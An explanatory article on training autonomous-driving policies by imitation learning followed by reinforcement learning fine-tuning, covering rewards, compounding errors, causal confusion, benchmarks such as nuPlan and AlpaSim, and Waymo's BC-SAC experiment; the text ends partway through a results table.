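# Reinforcement learning after imitation in the training of driving policies

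## Imitation, reinforcement learning and the two-stage recipe

A driving policy is a function that maps what a vehicle observes to what it does next. In current research it is usually a neural network, and engineers have two main ways of training it. Imitation learning fits the policy to recordings of expert driving, usually by people. Reinforcement learning lets the policy drive, almost always in a simulator, scores what happens, and adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

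Many systems now use a two-stage recipe, training a policy first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The first stage produces the imitation policy, and the second stage is reinforcement learning fine-tuning. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the wider term "post-training" for any later refinement of an imitation policy, with or without reinforcement learning.

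### The vocabulary, with a double-parked van

A car on a two-lane city street is thirty metres behind a delivery van that has stopped in its lane, and oncoming traffic occupies the other lane. A competent driver slows down, waits for a gap, passes the van and returns to the lane.

The state is everything that affects what happens next, including the position and speed of the car, the van and the oncoming vehicles, and the shape of the road. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the policy. A cyclist hidden behind the van is part of the state but does not appear in the camera image. Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, study a similar case, in which a truck hides an oncoming car from a driver turning left. Some researchers avoid the problem of perception by giving the policy exact object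 positions and maps from the simulator, which makes it a privileged policy.

The action is the policy's output at each step. It can be a steering angle and an acceleration, or a short path that a separate controller follows. The policy in *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) picks one path from a fixed list of 8,192, each covering the next four seconds.

A rollout is one run of the policy from a starting state until the car arrives, crashes or runs out of time. After each step the simulator computes a reward, and the sum of rewards over the rollout is the return. Most methods also multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γ to the power t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

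Suppose the reward is 1 for every second in which the car makes progress and −10 for a collision, which ends the rollout. Over ten seconds, three ways of responding to the van would produce the following total rewards.

| Rollout | Return without discount | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the van and drives on | 10 | 6.51 | 2.00 |
| Stops behind the van after four seconds | 4 | 3.44 | 1.88 |
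| Clips the van in the fifth second | −6 | −3.12 | 1.25 |

The order is the same in every column, but with γ = 0.5 the crash has a positive return and lies only 0.63 below a safe stop. Choosing the discount factor therefore means deciding how far ahead consequences should count. The weights are plausible, since NVIDIA's guide to its training software AlpaGym gives a sample reward with 1 for progress and −10 for a collision, plus −5 for leaving the road and a small penalty for distance from the recorded path.

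### The two objectives

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats driving as supervised prediction. In the notation of Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, it looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

where D is the set of recordings, s a recorded state and a the expert's action in it. In words: at every recorded moment, raise the probability that the policy gives to what the human did. For policies that put out a path, the training loss is usually a distance between the predicted path and the recorded one. This is less of a departure than it looks. Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026), in *OPTED*, point out that minimising absolute distance amounts to maximising log-probability under a particular bell-like distribution (the Laplace) of fixed width.

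Reinforcement learning maximises the expected return:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here R is the reward function. Unlike the behaviour cloning objective, this formula does not include the expert. Reinforcement learning also averages over states that the policy reaches by its own driving, rather than states that human drivers reached.

### Open loop and closed loop

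In open-loop training, the software shows the policy recorded frames one at a time and compares its steering with the human driver's. If the policy steers too little to the left in a recording of a human passing a van, the next frame still shows the car where the human put it, safely clear of the van. The policy can therefore make the same mistake in every frame and never hit anything.

In closed-loop training, the simulator moves the car according to the policy's action and generates the next observation from the car's new position. If the policy steers too little to avoid a van, the van looks larger in the next observation. Small errors can also add up until the car is somewhere no recorded driver has been, a distribution shift that motivates much of this work.

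Imitation gives the policy an example to follow in every recorded frame. When a driver passes a parked van, the recording shows how long she waited, how much room she left for its door and how she responded to oncoming traffic, so nobody has to write rules for these choices. But imitation doesn't measure which mistakes matter. A path 20 centimetres too close to the van has the same distance error as one 20 centimetres too far away. Imitation also provides no example for a car that is already halfway into the oncoming lane with a lorry approaching, unless a recorded driver was in the same situation.

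A closer fit to recorded driving is poor evidence of better driving. Da Col and colleagues gave a camera-based model more behaviour cloning on recordings from their simulator's scenes. Its average distance from the human path over three seconds fell from 4.34 metres to 0.60, but its closed-loop driving score also fell, from 26.5 to 12.8 per cent. The same training raised another model's score from 3.9 to 25.2 per cent, so more imitation is not harmful in itself.

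A reward supplies the missing information about consequences but has other shortcomings. The −10 arrives at the moment of the crash and doesn't indicate which earlier steering action caused it. If the policy never tries to swing out, it can't learn from its rollouts that passing earns a higher return. The reward also covers only what its designers put into it. Lu and colleagues found that a policy trained by reinforcement learning alone swerved more and accelerated abruptly. A worse problem is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its return through behaviour nobody wanted, such as squeezing past the van at speed because only progress is rewarded. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to avoid hand-writing the reward by inferring one that would explain recorded behaviour.

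Closed-loop training and reinforcement learning differ, although the literature often treats them as the same. A policy can drive in closed loop and learn from a teacher's corrections instead of a reward. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Lao Siji* to train the entry that came third in a simulator competition run by NVIDIA. Reinforcement learning can also run on recorded frames. The policy proposes several paths and a formula scores them, but the next frame comes from the recording regardless of which paths the policy proposed.

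The choice between open-loop and closed-loop post-training can make a large difference to safety. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares driving models on difficult target scenarios after each. AutoVLA's share of safe passages dropped from 0.595 to 0.227 after open-loop post-training, then rose to 0.785 after two closed-loop rounds. ReCogDrive's share rose both times, from 0.153 to 0.429 and then to 0.859.

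### The recipe, step by step

The system of Lim and colleagues is a recent and fairly typical example. In terms of what goes in and what comes out, the work runs like this:

1. Recorded driving goes in, and pairs of observations and expert paths come out. Lim and colleagues started from about 2,000 clips and added 1,400 more, partly chosen because they resembled scenes in which an early version of the model had failed.
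2. The pairs go in, and the imitation policy comes out. This stage need not be pure imitation. Lim and colleagues also trained their network to predict simulator scores for collisions, road-keeping and progress.
3. The imitation policy, a simulator, a set of scenes and a reward function go in, and scored rollouts come out. Here the team used 1,761 scenes and 48 simulator sessions in parallel, with two decisions per second. The reward multiplies route completion by alignment with the route, then subtracts penalties for straying sideways and for safety violations.
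4. The scored rollouts go in, and a slightly changed policy comes out. Lim and colleagues made the updates with PPO, an algorithm that keeps each change small, and added a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's action probabilities away from those of the imitation policy. They froze the original 48.3 million parameters and trained only 0.54 million new ones in the planner, plus a separate network that estimates returns.

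Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the team stops, and the result then goes to scenes that it has not trained on.

Imitation comes first because a policy that starts from random steering would hardly ever get past an obstacle such as a van, so there would be almost no good behavior to reinforce. *CIRL* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) made this argument early, on the grounds that starting from imitation confines the search to reasonable actions. Reinforcement learning from scratch is also expensive for large models, and Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, judged it infeasible for a model the size of theirs.

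Lu and colleagues at Waymo merge the two stages into one, maximising the expected return plus λ times the log-probability of the expert's actions. The weight λ sets how much imitation counts. Both terms guide the policy in situations close to the recorded ones, while the reward mostly guides it in situations far from them. Cao and colleagues instead use imitation to learn separate driving styles, such as timid and aggressive, and reinforcement learning to learn when to switch between them.

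### Where researchers test these policies

The most common test environments differ in how other road users behave. In log replay, they repeat their recorded movements whatever the policy does, so an oncoming car will not brake if the policy's vehicle pulls out around a van. In environments with reactive traffic, other road users respond to the policy's vehicle.

- CARLA is a driving simulator built on a game engine, with artificial towns. Its longest6 v2 benchmark has 36 routes of one to two kilometres on average, each with several dangerous situations. Bench2Drive, also in CARLA, has 220 routes of about 150 metres with one such situation each. Both report a driving score and the share of routes completed successfully.
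- nuPlan is a body of recorded human driving and the tools around it. Other tests draw on it, among them NAVSIM and one of the two tracks in NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), which publishes a capability score and a safety metric for each policy.
- NAVSIM lets the policy plan once from recorded observations and unrolls that plan for a few seconds. The score combines collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress. Version 2 adds synthetic follow-up views and further traffic rules.
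- AlpaSim replays real streets as three-dimensional reconstructions. NVIDIA released it with about 900 scenes of 20 seconds each. It renders each new camera view from wherever the last action put the car, as *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes.

Gao and colleagues give the exact scoring for the challenge's other track, which uses NVIDIA's own recordings and log replay. A rollout scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays four metres or more from the route corridor. Otherwise the score rises with progress and reaches its maximum at 80 per cent of the distance in the recording.

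Yang and colleagues class the first version of NAVSIM as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics. Results from Gao and colleagues suggest that this classification matters, since the NAVSIM ranking clearly did not hold on AlpaSim. Of the four models they tested on both without any AlpaSim training, the driver-assistance system openpilot had the lowest NAVSIM score (82.0) and the highest AlpaSim score (0.377). The planner DrivoR scored 93.7 on NAVSIM and 0.349 on AlpaSim. The small AlpaSim gap between the two is weak evidence that openpilot drives better, because openpilot ran behind the team's own speed-control layer.

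### From CIRL to large driving models

Behaviour cloning was used for driving long before reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) traces it to ALVINN, a road-following network of the late 1980s. In 2018, Liang and colleagues combined the two methods in the CARLA simulator. They trained a network on human driving, copied its weights into a reinforcement learning agent and trained the agent further in the simulator. They claimed theirs was the first policy trained by reinforcement learning to outperform supervised imitation in a high-fidelity driving simulator.

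Their reward shows how young the field was. It deducted 100 points for any overlap with the opposite lane, as much as for hitting another car. A car passing a double-parked van would have lost 100 points at every step it spent in the oncoming lane.

Later work scaled up closed-loop training, often using privileged policies because a simulator runs far faster when it doesn't have to render images. *DriveZero* (2026) names CarPlanner and CaRL as steps in this development, and PlannerRFT as a system that fine-tunes an imitation-trained planner with closed-loop reinforcement learning.

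In 2025 and 2026 researchers turned to vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and text and output driving actions, sometimes with a written explanation. According to Yang and colleagues, most reinforcement learning for these models uses variants of GRPO, an algorithm also used to train language models, which scores each attempt against others from the same starting point. Much of this training still uses recorded frames. Da Col and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that nobody had yet shown practical reinforcement learning of camera-based policies at the scale that superhuman driving would need.

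Shi and colleagues froze an imitation-trained vision-language-action model and trained a small add-on to correct its planned paths, running 64 copies of CARLA for about six days. On longest6 v2, the driving score rose from 18.4 to 39.9 and the share of successful routes rose from zero to 25 per cent. On Bench2Drive, their model scored 85.9, slightly above the 85.1 of SimLingo, the imitation-trained model on which they based their design and which uses the same underlying network. The gain may be smaller on Bench2Drive partly because its shorter routes leave less distance for errors to build up, but the benchmarks also differ in their traffic and mix of situations.

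## Finding out where an imitation policy fails

Errors have more time to build up on long routes, but an imitation policy can also fail on short ones. It may brake late because it has learned to keep its current speed, or pass too close to a pedestrian because its training loss measured only the distance from a recorded path. Identifying the fault before starting reinforcement learning is worthwhile because each needs a different remedy.

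### Small errors that accumulate

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on how far small errors can add up, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in an earlier paper. Suppose a drive lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, where a cost of 1 might mean that the car is outside its lane. Let ε be the policy's error rate on the expert's drives, which is the probability, averaged over the steps, that it picks a different action from the expert. If J is the expected total cost of a drive, π the policy and π* the expert, then

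$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

To derive this, start the policy and the expert in the same state, under the same conditions. As long as they choose the same actions, they stay in the same state. Write ε with a subscript t for the policy's error rate at step t of the expert's drives. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is then at most that rate. After the mistake anything may happen, and in the worst case each of the T − t + 1 steps from there to the end costs 1 more than the expert's. Adding up over all possible times of the first mistake gives

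$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t=T^2\varepsilon$$

Suppose a policy has an error rate of 0.001 per step and drives for 100 steps. If it recovers at once, each mistake spoils one step, and the expected number of bad steps is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. If it never recovers, a mistake at the first step spoils 100 steps and a mistake at the second spoils 99, so the expected number is 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or about 5. The formula T²ε gives 10 because it also covers policies whose mistakes all come early. At ten decisions a second, 100 steps last ten seconds. Over 20 seconds, the length of an AlpaSim scene, the expected number of bad steps doubles to 0.2 with instant recovery but rises to about 19 with none.

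Most driving mistakes fall in between. Ross and colleagues show that if an expert who takes over after a mistake can always correct it at an extra cost of at most u, the policy's total extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 10, the limit in the example is one bad step. But ε here is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, which recordings of good driving do not measure.

Researchers can test where an imitation policy fails by putting the car in situations the expert never encountered. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) started a simulated car before a bend in 20 different ways, varying its speed, heading and distance from the lane centre. Their behaviour-cloned policy did not recover in any of them.

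### When the bound is too pessimistic

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that behaviour cloning suffers less from long drives than the quadratic bound suggests. An error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps means an average of 0.1 mistakes per drive. The policy might make one mistake in every tenth drive, or it might get every step wrong in one drive in 1,000 and make no mistakes in the rest. In the second case, the expected number of bad steps per drive is at most 0.1 even if the policy never recovers after leaving the expert's path, because it leaves that path in only one drive in 1,000.

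Foster and colleagues therefore look at the share of drives that contain any mistake at all. They show that behaviour cloning with the log-probability objective keeps this share low. With n recorded drives and a finite set Π of candidate policies, the extra cost is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

$$8\,T\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

This grows in proportion to T, as long as three conditions hold:

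- Π contains a policy that acts exactly like the expert.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step. Otherwise log |Π| itself grows with T.
- The expert always does the same thing in the same state.

If the expert's choices vary, the number of recordings needed can grow with T² again. The quadratic dependence on T can also return in the simplest version of behaviour cloning when no candidate policy acts like the expert, because training cannot then remove the mismatch. The log-probability objective avoids this only under a stricter measure of the mismatch.

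The experiments fit the theory. For a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, tested in episodes of 50 to 500 steps, longer episodes did not noticeably widen the gap between imitator and expert. In a toy lane-changing task, the gap widened slightly. But Foster and colleagues gave each imitator the same network architecture as its expert, so a perfect copy of the expert was always possible.

Nobody can guarantee that for human drivers. Driving policies share their parameters across steps, but two people behind the same double-parked van may make different choices, and one may be reacting to something outside the camera's view. The quadratic bound is therefore best read as a warning about what can happen, and the displacement test shows whether it happens for a particular policy.

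### Shortcuts in the recordings

A policy can also match the expert for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so a policy that brakes when the light is on has a low training loss and does well on held-out recordings. On the road, however, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so it can't prompt the policy to start braking. A policy trained with the dashboard hidden drives better, although it has less information.

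This is called causal confusion. The dashboard light is only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the previous action to the policy's inputs in several control tasks and games. In Pong, the policy with the extra input had a lower loss on held-out recordings but scored worse when it played.

In driving, imitation policies usually go wrong by relying on the car's own motion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, in which the policy learns to repeat the previous action, which it can infer from its recent observations. Suppose the car makes ten decisions a second and the driver switches between cruising and braking once every ten seconds. A policy that always repeats the last action is right in 99 frames out of 100 and wrong only in the frame where the driver switches. Real policies are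 less extreme, and they typically brake late. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which describes an imitation-only training recipe, attributes the late braking to the recorded driving, which is mostly uneventful, so extrapolating the current speed explains most of the future speed.

De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game GTA V with and without the car's past positions as input. The policy with this history had a lower error on held-out recordings, but it needed more human interventions (2.94 compared with 1.30) and had more collisions (6.49 compared with 3.38). The collision figures varied widely, so their exact ratio means little.

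Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found something similar on nuPlan. Giving a simple learned planner two seconds of the car's past motion as well as its current state raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 out of 100, but lowered its closed-loop score in reactive traffic from 51 to 38. When the planner also received the centre line of its lane, the history made no difference to that closed-loop score, so the harm depends on the policy's other inputs.

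Changing one input while keeping the rest of the scene the same can show whether a policy relies on a shortcut. For example, a network that receives its own past motion may learn to stop at a stop sign only if it is already slowing down. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues deleted the past motion from half of the training examples. They ran their final model in 20 scenarios with and without stop signs, and in 20 with and without other vehicles, and it behaved correctly in all of them.

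de Haan and colleagues built a more systematic version of the test. They trained one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, let it drive with different subsets, and looked for the subset that earned the highest return. This needs a simulator and a reward but no further help from the expert. Later work uses other signals to find the relevant inputs, such as human gaze in *GABRIL* (2025) or changes to the starting state in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* by Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023).

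### What the imitation loss leaves out

Suppose a car is creeping down a narrow street past a pedestrian who has stepped back against a wall. The recorded driver leaves 25 centimetres between the mirror and the pedestrian, with plenty of room on the other side. If a policy steered the car 30 centimetres closer to the pedestrian, the mirror would hit them, but an error of the same size in the other direction would be harmless.

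| Policy's path | Distance error | Squared error | Gap to the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm further away | 0.30 m | 0.09 m² | 55 cm |
| 30 cm nearer | 0.30 m | 0.09 m² | none: the mirror hits her |

As with the double-parked van, the imitation loss corrects both errors equally strongly. Averaging also hides rare errors. If the policy makes the dangerous error in one frame out of 10,000 and drives perfectly otherwise, its mean distance error is 0.03 millimetres.

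More accurate prediction would remove both errors, but no policy predicts perfectly, and the loss does not favor safe errors over dangerous ones. The recordings do not help much either. Bansal and colleagues point out that their training data contained no real collisions, so the policy could only learn to avoid them indirectly.

An easy way to check for this fault is to compare the distance errors of planned paths that led to a collision with those of harmless plans. If the errors are similar, the loss does not distinguish between the two groups, and lowering its average is unlikely to solve the problem.

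### What 30 million examples did not teach

*ChauffeurNet* is a useful historical case because Bansal and colleagues at Waymo met all of these problems in one system. They had about 60 days of continuous expert driving, which their summary gives as 30 million examples and their account of the data as about 26 million. The policy received a top-down map showing the road, the traffic lights and boxes for other road users, so it did not have to interpret camera images. It output a path for a separate controller to follow.

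Behaviour cloning was enough to teach the policy to handle stop signs, red lights and lane following, but when a car was parked at the side of a narrow street, the policy sometimes got stuck and sometimes drove into the parked car.

The team then created examples of bad driving from good recordings. They took a recorded path, shifted its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve through the new point back to the original start and end. They deliberately let some of these altered paths run off the road or through other vehicles, because they had also added losses for overlapping with another object or leaving the road, and those losses have little effect if the training data contains no such cases.

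Finally, they reduced the influence of imitation. One version halved the weight of the imitation losses. Another switched them off for a random half of the examples, leaving only the added losses. The table gives the results for 20 variations of each situation.

| Training | Recovers after displacement | Hits the parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | never | about half the time |
| With altered paths | about half the time | about half the time |
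| With altered paths and added losses | about half the time | about half the time |
| The same, imitation weight halved | always | about half the time |
| The same, imitation switched off for half the examples | always | 10% |

Training on altered paths helped the car return to its lane, as expected if accumulating error was the problem. It had no visible effect on how the policy handled the parked car. That improved only when the policy trained on some examples where collisions were penalized but departures from the human path were not. Twenty variations is a small sample, and in a third situation, with a slow car ahead, the version with half the imitation weight did better than the final model, which twice tried to overtake and grazed the edge of the road.

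The final model later drove a real car, but Bansal and colleagues judged it not fully competitive with conventional motion planning. They suggested using reinforcement learning in simulation to practise rare and highly interactive situations.

### Open-loop accuracy and closed-loop driving

The final *ChauffeurNet* model drove far better than the behaviour-cloned one, but it had larger errors in open-loop tests on 10,000 recorded examples. Dauner and colleagues found this pattern across a range of planners. They ran 1,118 nuPlan scenarios of 15 seconds each and compared two scores, both from 0 to 100. The open-loop score measures how closely a plan matches the human path over the next eight seconds. The closed-loop score combines collisions, road-keeping, progress, comfort and similar measures.

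| Planner | Method | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules: follow the lane, keep a distance | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules: simulate 15 paths, choose the best | 42 | 92 |
| PlanCNN | Learned, without the car's own motion | 64 | 72 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| PDM-Open | Learned, from lane centre and own motion only | 86 | 54 |
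| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with a learned long-range correction | 84 | 92 |

PDM-Open, a small network that receives no information about other road users, has the best open-loop score among these planners. It matched human paths well because people mostly follow their lane. In one simulated example that Dauner and colleagues show, its errors built up until it left the road. PlanCNN has the best closed-loop score among the purely learned planners. Dauner and colleagues suggest that this may be because its input leaves out the car's own motion, which would fit the copycat problem.

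PDM-Hybrid shows that the open-loop score can have little to do with how well a planner drives. The controller in nuPlan uses only the first two seconds of a plan. PDM-Hybrid keeps those two seconds from a rule-based planner and uses a network to adjust the rest, which raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove. When the network also adjusted the first two seconds, the closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

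These results do not prove that rule-based planners drive better than learned ones in general. PDM-Closed chooses its paths using a formula close to the nuPlan score, and it never changes lanes. All the planners received exact object positions and detailed maps. The other cars in the simulation appear too aggressive in log replay and are unrealistically passive in reactive traffic. Even the recorded human path scored only 80 in reactive traffic, partly because the controller did not always follow it accurately.

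Two policies with similarly low open-loop errors can drive very differently. Da Col and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5, a large vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, on the same AlpaSim scenes as the smaller model whose driving score had fallen to 12.8 per cent after more behaviour cloning. Their average distance errors were almost equal, at 0.57 metres for Alpamayo and 0.60 metres for the smaller model, but Alpamayo's driving score was 55.2 per cent.

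### Whether more data is the cure

More recordings should lower the error rate and so reduce the drift that builds up over a drive. They also help where the training data lacks a kind of driving. VaVAM, another model in the experiments of Da Col and colleagues, learned to drive from recordings in which fewer than 1 per cent of scenes exceeded 50 km/h, compared with 22 per cent of the AlpaSim scenes. At motorway speed it planned paths too slow for the moving car, and the controller turned the implied braking into swerves. Adding recordings of fast driving would be an obvious fix to try.

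Collecting more recordings is less effective against shortcuts. If the brake light comes on with every press of the pedal, a million more recordings will contain the same pattern. De Haan and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations in their control tasks and found that ordinary policies approached the expert's performance as the data grew. Policies that also received the previous action as input needed many more demonstrations to do so, or never did. More recordings also add few examples of collisions, because expert drivers rarely have any.

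Current driving models provide little evidence of how much more pre-training data would help. Da Col and colleagues write that adding pre-training data alone brings diminishing returns, but their experiments do not vary the amount of pre-training data. KE:SAI trained a camera-based policy on about 1,800 hours of public recordings and reports a better AlpaSim result than Alpamayo 1, which NVIDIA trained on 80,000 hours. A larger dataset therefore does not guarantee a better driver. We can infer little from this comparison about how much either model would gain from more data, because the two differ in architecture, size and training method.

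A proper test of whether imitation has reached its limit would involve training the same model on increasing amounts of data and scoring every version in the same closed-loop scenes. Without those results, the claim that it has is a reasonable guess based on how the loss works. The failure rates that Lu and colleagues measured for a policy trained on 100,000 miles of Waymo driving give a better idea of where ordinary imitation fails.

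### A short diagnostic procedure

The following order puts the cheapest explanations first. Use scenes that the policy has not trained on, and keep the same scenes throughout.

1. **Check the equipment.** Send the recorded human path through the same controller and simulator. If the car still crashes or drifts, fix that before blaming the policy. Then check whether the controller can handle the policy's own plans. For VaVAM, after fine-tuning, a limit on combined braking and cornering raised the driving score from 37.1 to 50.6 per cent without any change to the model.
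2. **Run the policy in closed loop.** For each failure, save the last few seconds before it and note the first visible departure from sensible driving. The collision itself often comes much later.
3. **Displace the car.** Start it half a metre to one side, or at a slight angle, at several speeds. If it drives well from the recorded position and cannot get back from the new one, accumulating error is the likely cause.
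4. **Change one input at a time.** Remove the stop sign, add a stationary car, or replace the past motion with that of a car at constant speed. A policy that brakes only when its history already shows braking has the copycat problem. Use realistic replacements, since a blank input may confuse the policy simply because it is unfamiliar.
5. **Compare errors with outcomes.** Simulate planned paths with similar distance errors and record which of them end in a collision or a near miss. If harmful and harmless plans have similar errors, the policy needs training that takes consequences into account.
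6. **Vary the data.** Train on a quarter, half and all of the recordings, and repeat the closed-loop test each time. If failures are still falling steadily, collect more recordings of the situations that cause them. If failures have levelled off while the open-loop error keeps falling, closed-loop training is the better investment.

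## Waymo's experiment on 100,000 miles of driving

In December 2022, Lu and colleagues published a comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning for driving. They describe it as the first work to combine the two in driving using large amounts of real human data. The policies were modest by current standards, and they received the positions of other road users from Waymo's perception system instead of camera images. The experiment is still a useful reference because the paper gives the reward, the training settings, results on easy and hard scenes, and a count of failures by cause.

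### Recordings and difficult scenes

Waymo's vehicles had recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, storing the state of the car and its surroundings 15 times a second. Lu and colleagues cut the recordings into ten-second segments and used 6.4 million for training and 10,000 for testing. They put everything a vehicle recorded on a given day into the same set, so that the test set would not contain near-copies of training scenes.

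Most driving of this kind is uneventful. For *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) inspected a random sample of Waymo recordings and estimated that in half of them only the car itself was moving. They built a classifier that ranks segments by difficulty, and Lu and colleagues used the same approach to pick out hard scenes.

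The classifier predicts whether a planner would crash, or nearly crash, if it drove the scene in simulation. Its labels came from Waymo's routine testing, in which several unfinished planners drive recorded scenes and people review the outcomes. Learning from several planners should make the classifier's score depend more on the scene than on one planner's quirks. Its input is a compressed form of two overhead pictures, one of the car's path and one of the road and everyone else's movements. The training set had 5,600 scenes with a collision or near miss and 80,000 without. Because Bronstein and colleagues had discarded most of the harmless examples, the score only ranks scenes and is not a probability.

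Waymo's researchers then trained imitation policies on different subsets, each a tenth of their data. On a representative test set, the policy trained on a random tenth had a failure rate of 3.28 per cent, about the same as the 3.33 per cent for the policy trained on all the data. Training on the hardest tenth lowered the collision rate from 1.50 to 1.23 per cent, but in easy scenes the policy did no better and was more likely to leave the road or its route. The lowest overall failure rate, 2.92 per cent, came from starting with equal shares of every difficulty level and gradually shifting towards the hard ones.

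Lu and colleagues took the simpler approach of training on fixed subsets. They ranked a separate collection of 4 million segments from another period and kept the hardest 1, 10 and 50 per cent. The hardest 1 per cent gave 40,000 segments for training and 1,200 for testing, and the hardest 10 per cent gave 400,000 and 19,000.

### The four methods

In the simulator, the policy sets steering and acceleration, a simple model of a car's motion computes its next position, and everybody else follows log replay. Lu and colleagues compared four ways of training the policy:

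- Behaviour cloning (BC) learns from recorded frames alone. Here it picks one of 217 combinations of steering and acceleration at each step.
- MGAIL, a form of adversarial imitation, drives in closed loop and learns to make its driving indistinguishable from the recordings. It receives no reward for safety.
- SAC, short for soft actor-critic, is a reinforcement learning algorithm. It learns from the reward and never sees the human's actions.
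- BC-SAC combines SAC with the behaviour cloning objective.

BC-SAC is the method outlined earlier, which maximises the expected return plus λ times the log-probability of the human's actions. It trains two networks, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic Q(s, a), which estimates the return that follows if the car takes action a in state s. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, training moves the critic's estimate towards

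$$r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\bar{Q}(s',a')-\log\pi(a'\mid s')\big]$$

Here Q̄ is a copy of the critic that this update leaves unchanged. The logarithm adds a bonus for keeping several actions probable, so that the policy goes on trying alternatives. The actor then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)+\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

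where the entropy H measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions. If steering towards a parked car leads to penalties a few steps later, the critic lowers its estimate for that action and the actor makes it less likely.

In practice, Lu and colleagues alternated between the two parts instead of adding them in a single update. They ran eight reinforcement learning updates for every imitation update and gave the imitation updates half the actor's learning rate. They found these settings by grid search.

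The experiment tests reinforcement learning after imitation only indirectly, because it has no separate imitation stage. *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine Tuning for Autonomous Driving*, a later paper by Peng, Luo and colleagues that shares some authors with this one, does use two stages. They fine-tuned already trained models of road users by reinforcement learning in closed loop, and report better collision rates on Waymo's benchmark for simulated traffic.

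### A reward for keeping a distance

The reward is the sum of two terms:

$$R_{\text{collision}}=\min(d-1,\;0)$$

$$R_{\text{off-road}}=\operatorname{clip}(-1-e,\;-2,\;0)$$

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and e is the distance to the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. The clip function keeps the second term between −2 and 0.

| Situation | Calculation | Reward from this term |
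|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m from another car | 0.4 − 1 | −0.6 |
| Touching another car | 0 − 1 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 m inside the road edge | −1 + 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 m beyond the road edge | −1 − 0.5 | −1.5 |

A car that is 0.4 metres from its neighbour and 0.5 metres inside the edge receives −1.1 for that step. The policy is therefore penalised for getting too close, before the car collides or leaves the road. Lu and colleagues found that this graded penalty led to fewer failures than a flat −1 for each collision or departure from the road. Giving the collision and off-road terms roughly equal weight also worked better than favouring one of them.

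Nothing in this reward encourages the car to move. Suppose the car passes a double-parked van with 0.6 metres to spare. The penalty is 0.4 per step, or 12 over two seconds at 15 steps a second, before discounting. Waiting more than a metre behind the van incurs no penalty. The reward alone therefore favours waiting, and the incentive to pass has to come from the imitation term. Lu and colleagues intended this division of labour so that they wouldn't have to write a reward for everything that makes driving natural.

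The discount factor of 0.92 also leaves much for the policy to learn by imitation. If the policy acts as often as the recordings are sampled, a penalty one second away counts for 29 per cent of its value, and a penalty two seconds away for 8 per cent. The critic's estimates therefore mostly reflect imminent danger, and smooth braking for a distant obstacle probably depends more on imitating human drivers.

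### Results on the hardest scenes

A segment counts as a failure if the car touches another object or leaves the drivable surface. The table gives failure rates on the hardest 1 per cent of scenes, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Trained on all scenes | Trained on the hardest 10% | Trained on the hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 9.74% | 5.79% | 7.66% |
| MGAIL | 7.28% | 4.21% | 4.24% |
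| SAC | 5.29% | 4.33% | 4.15% |
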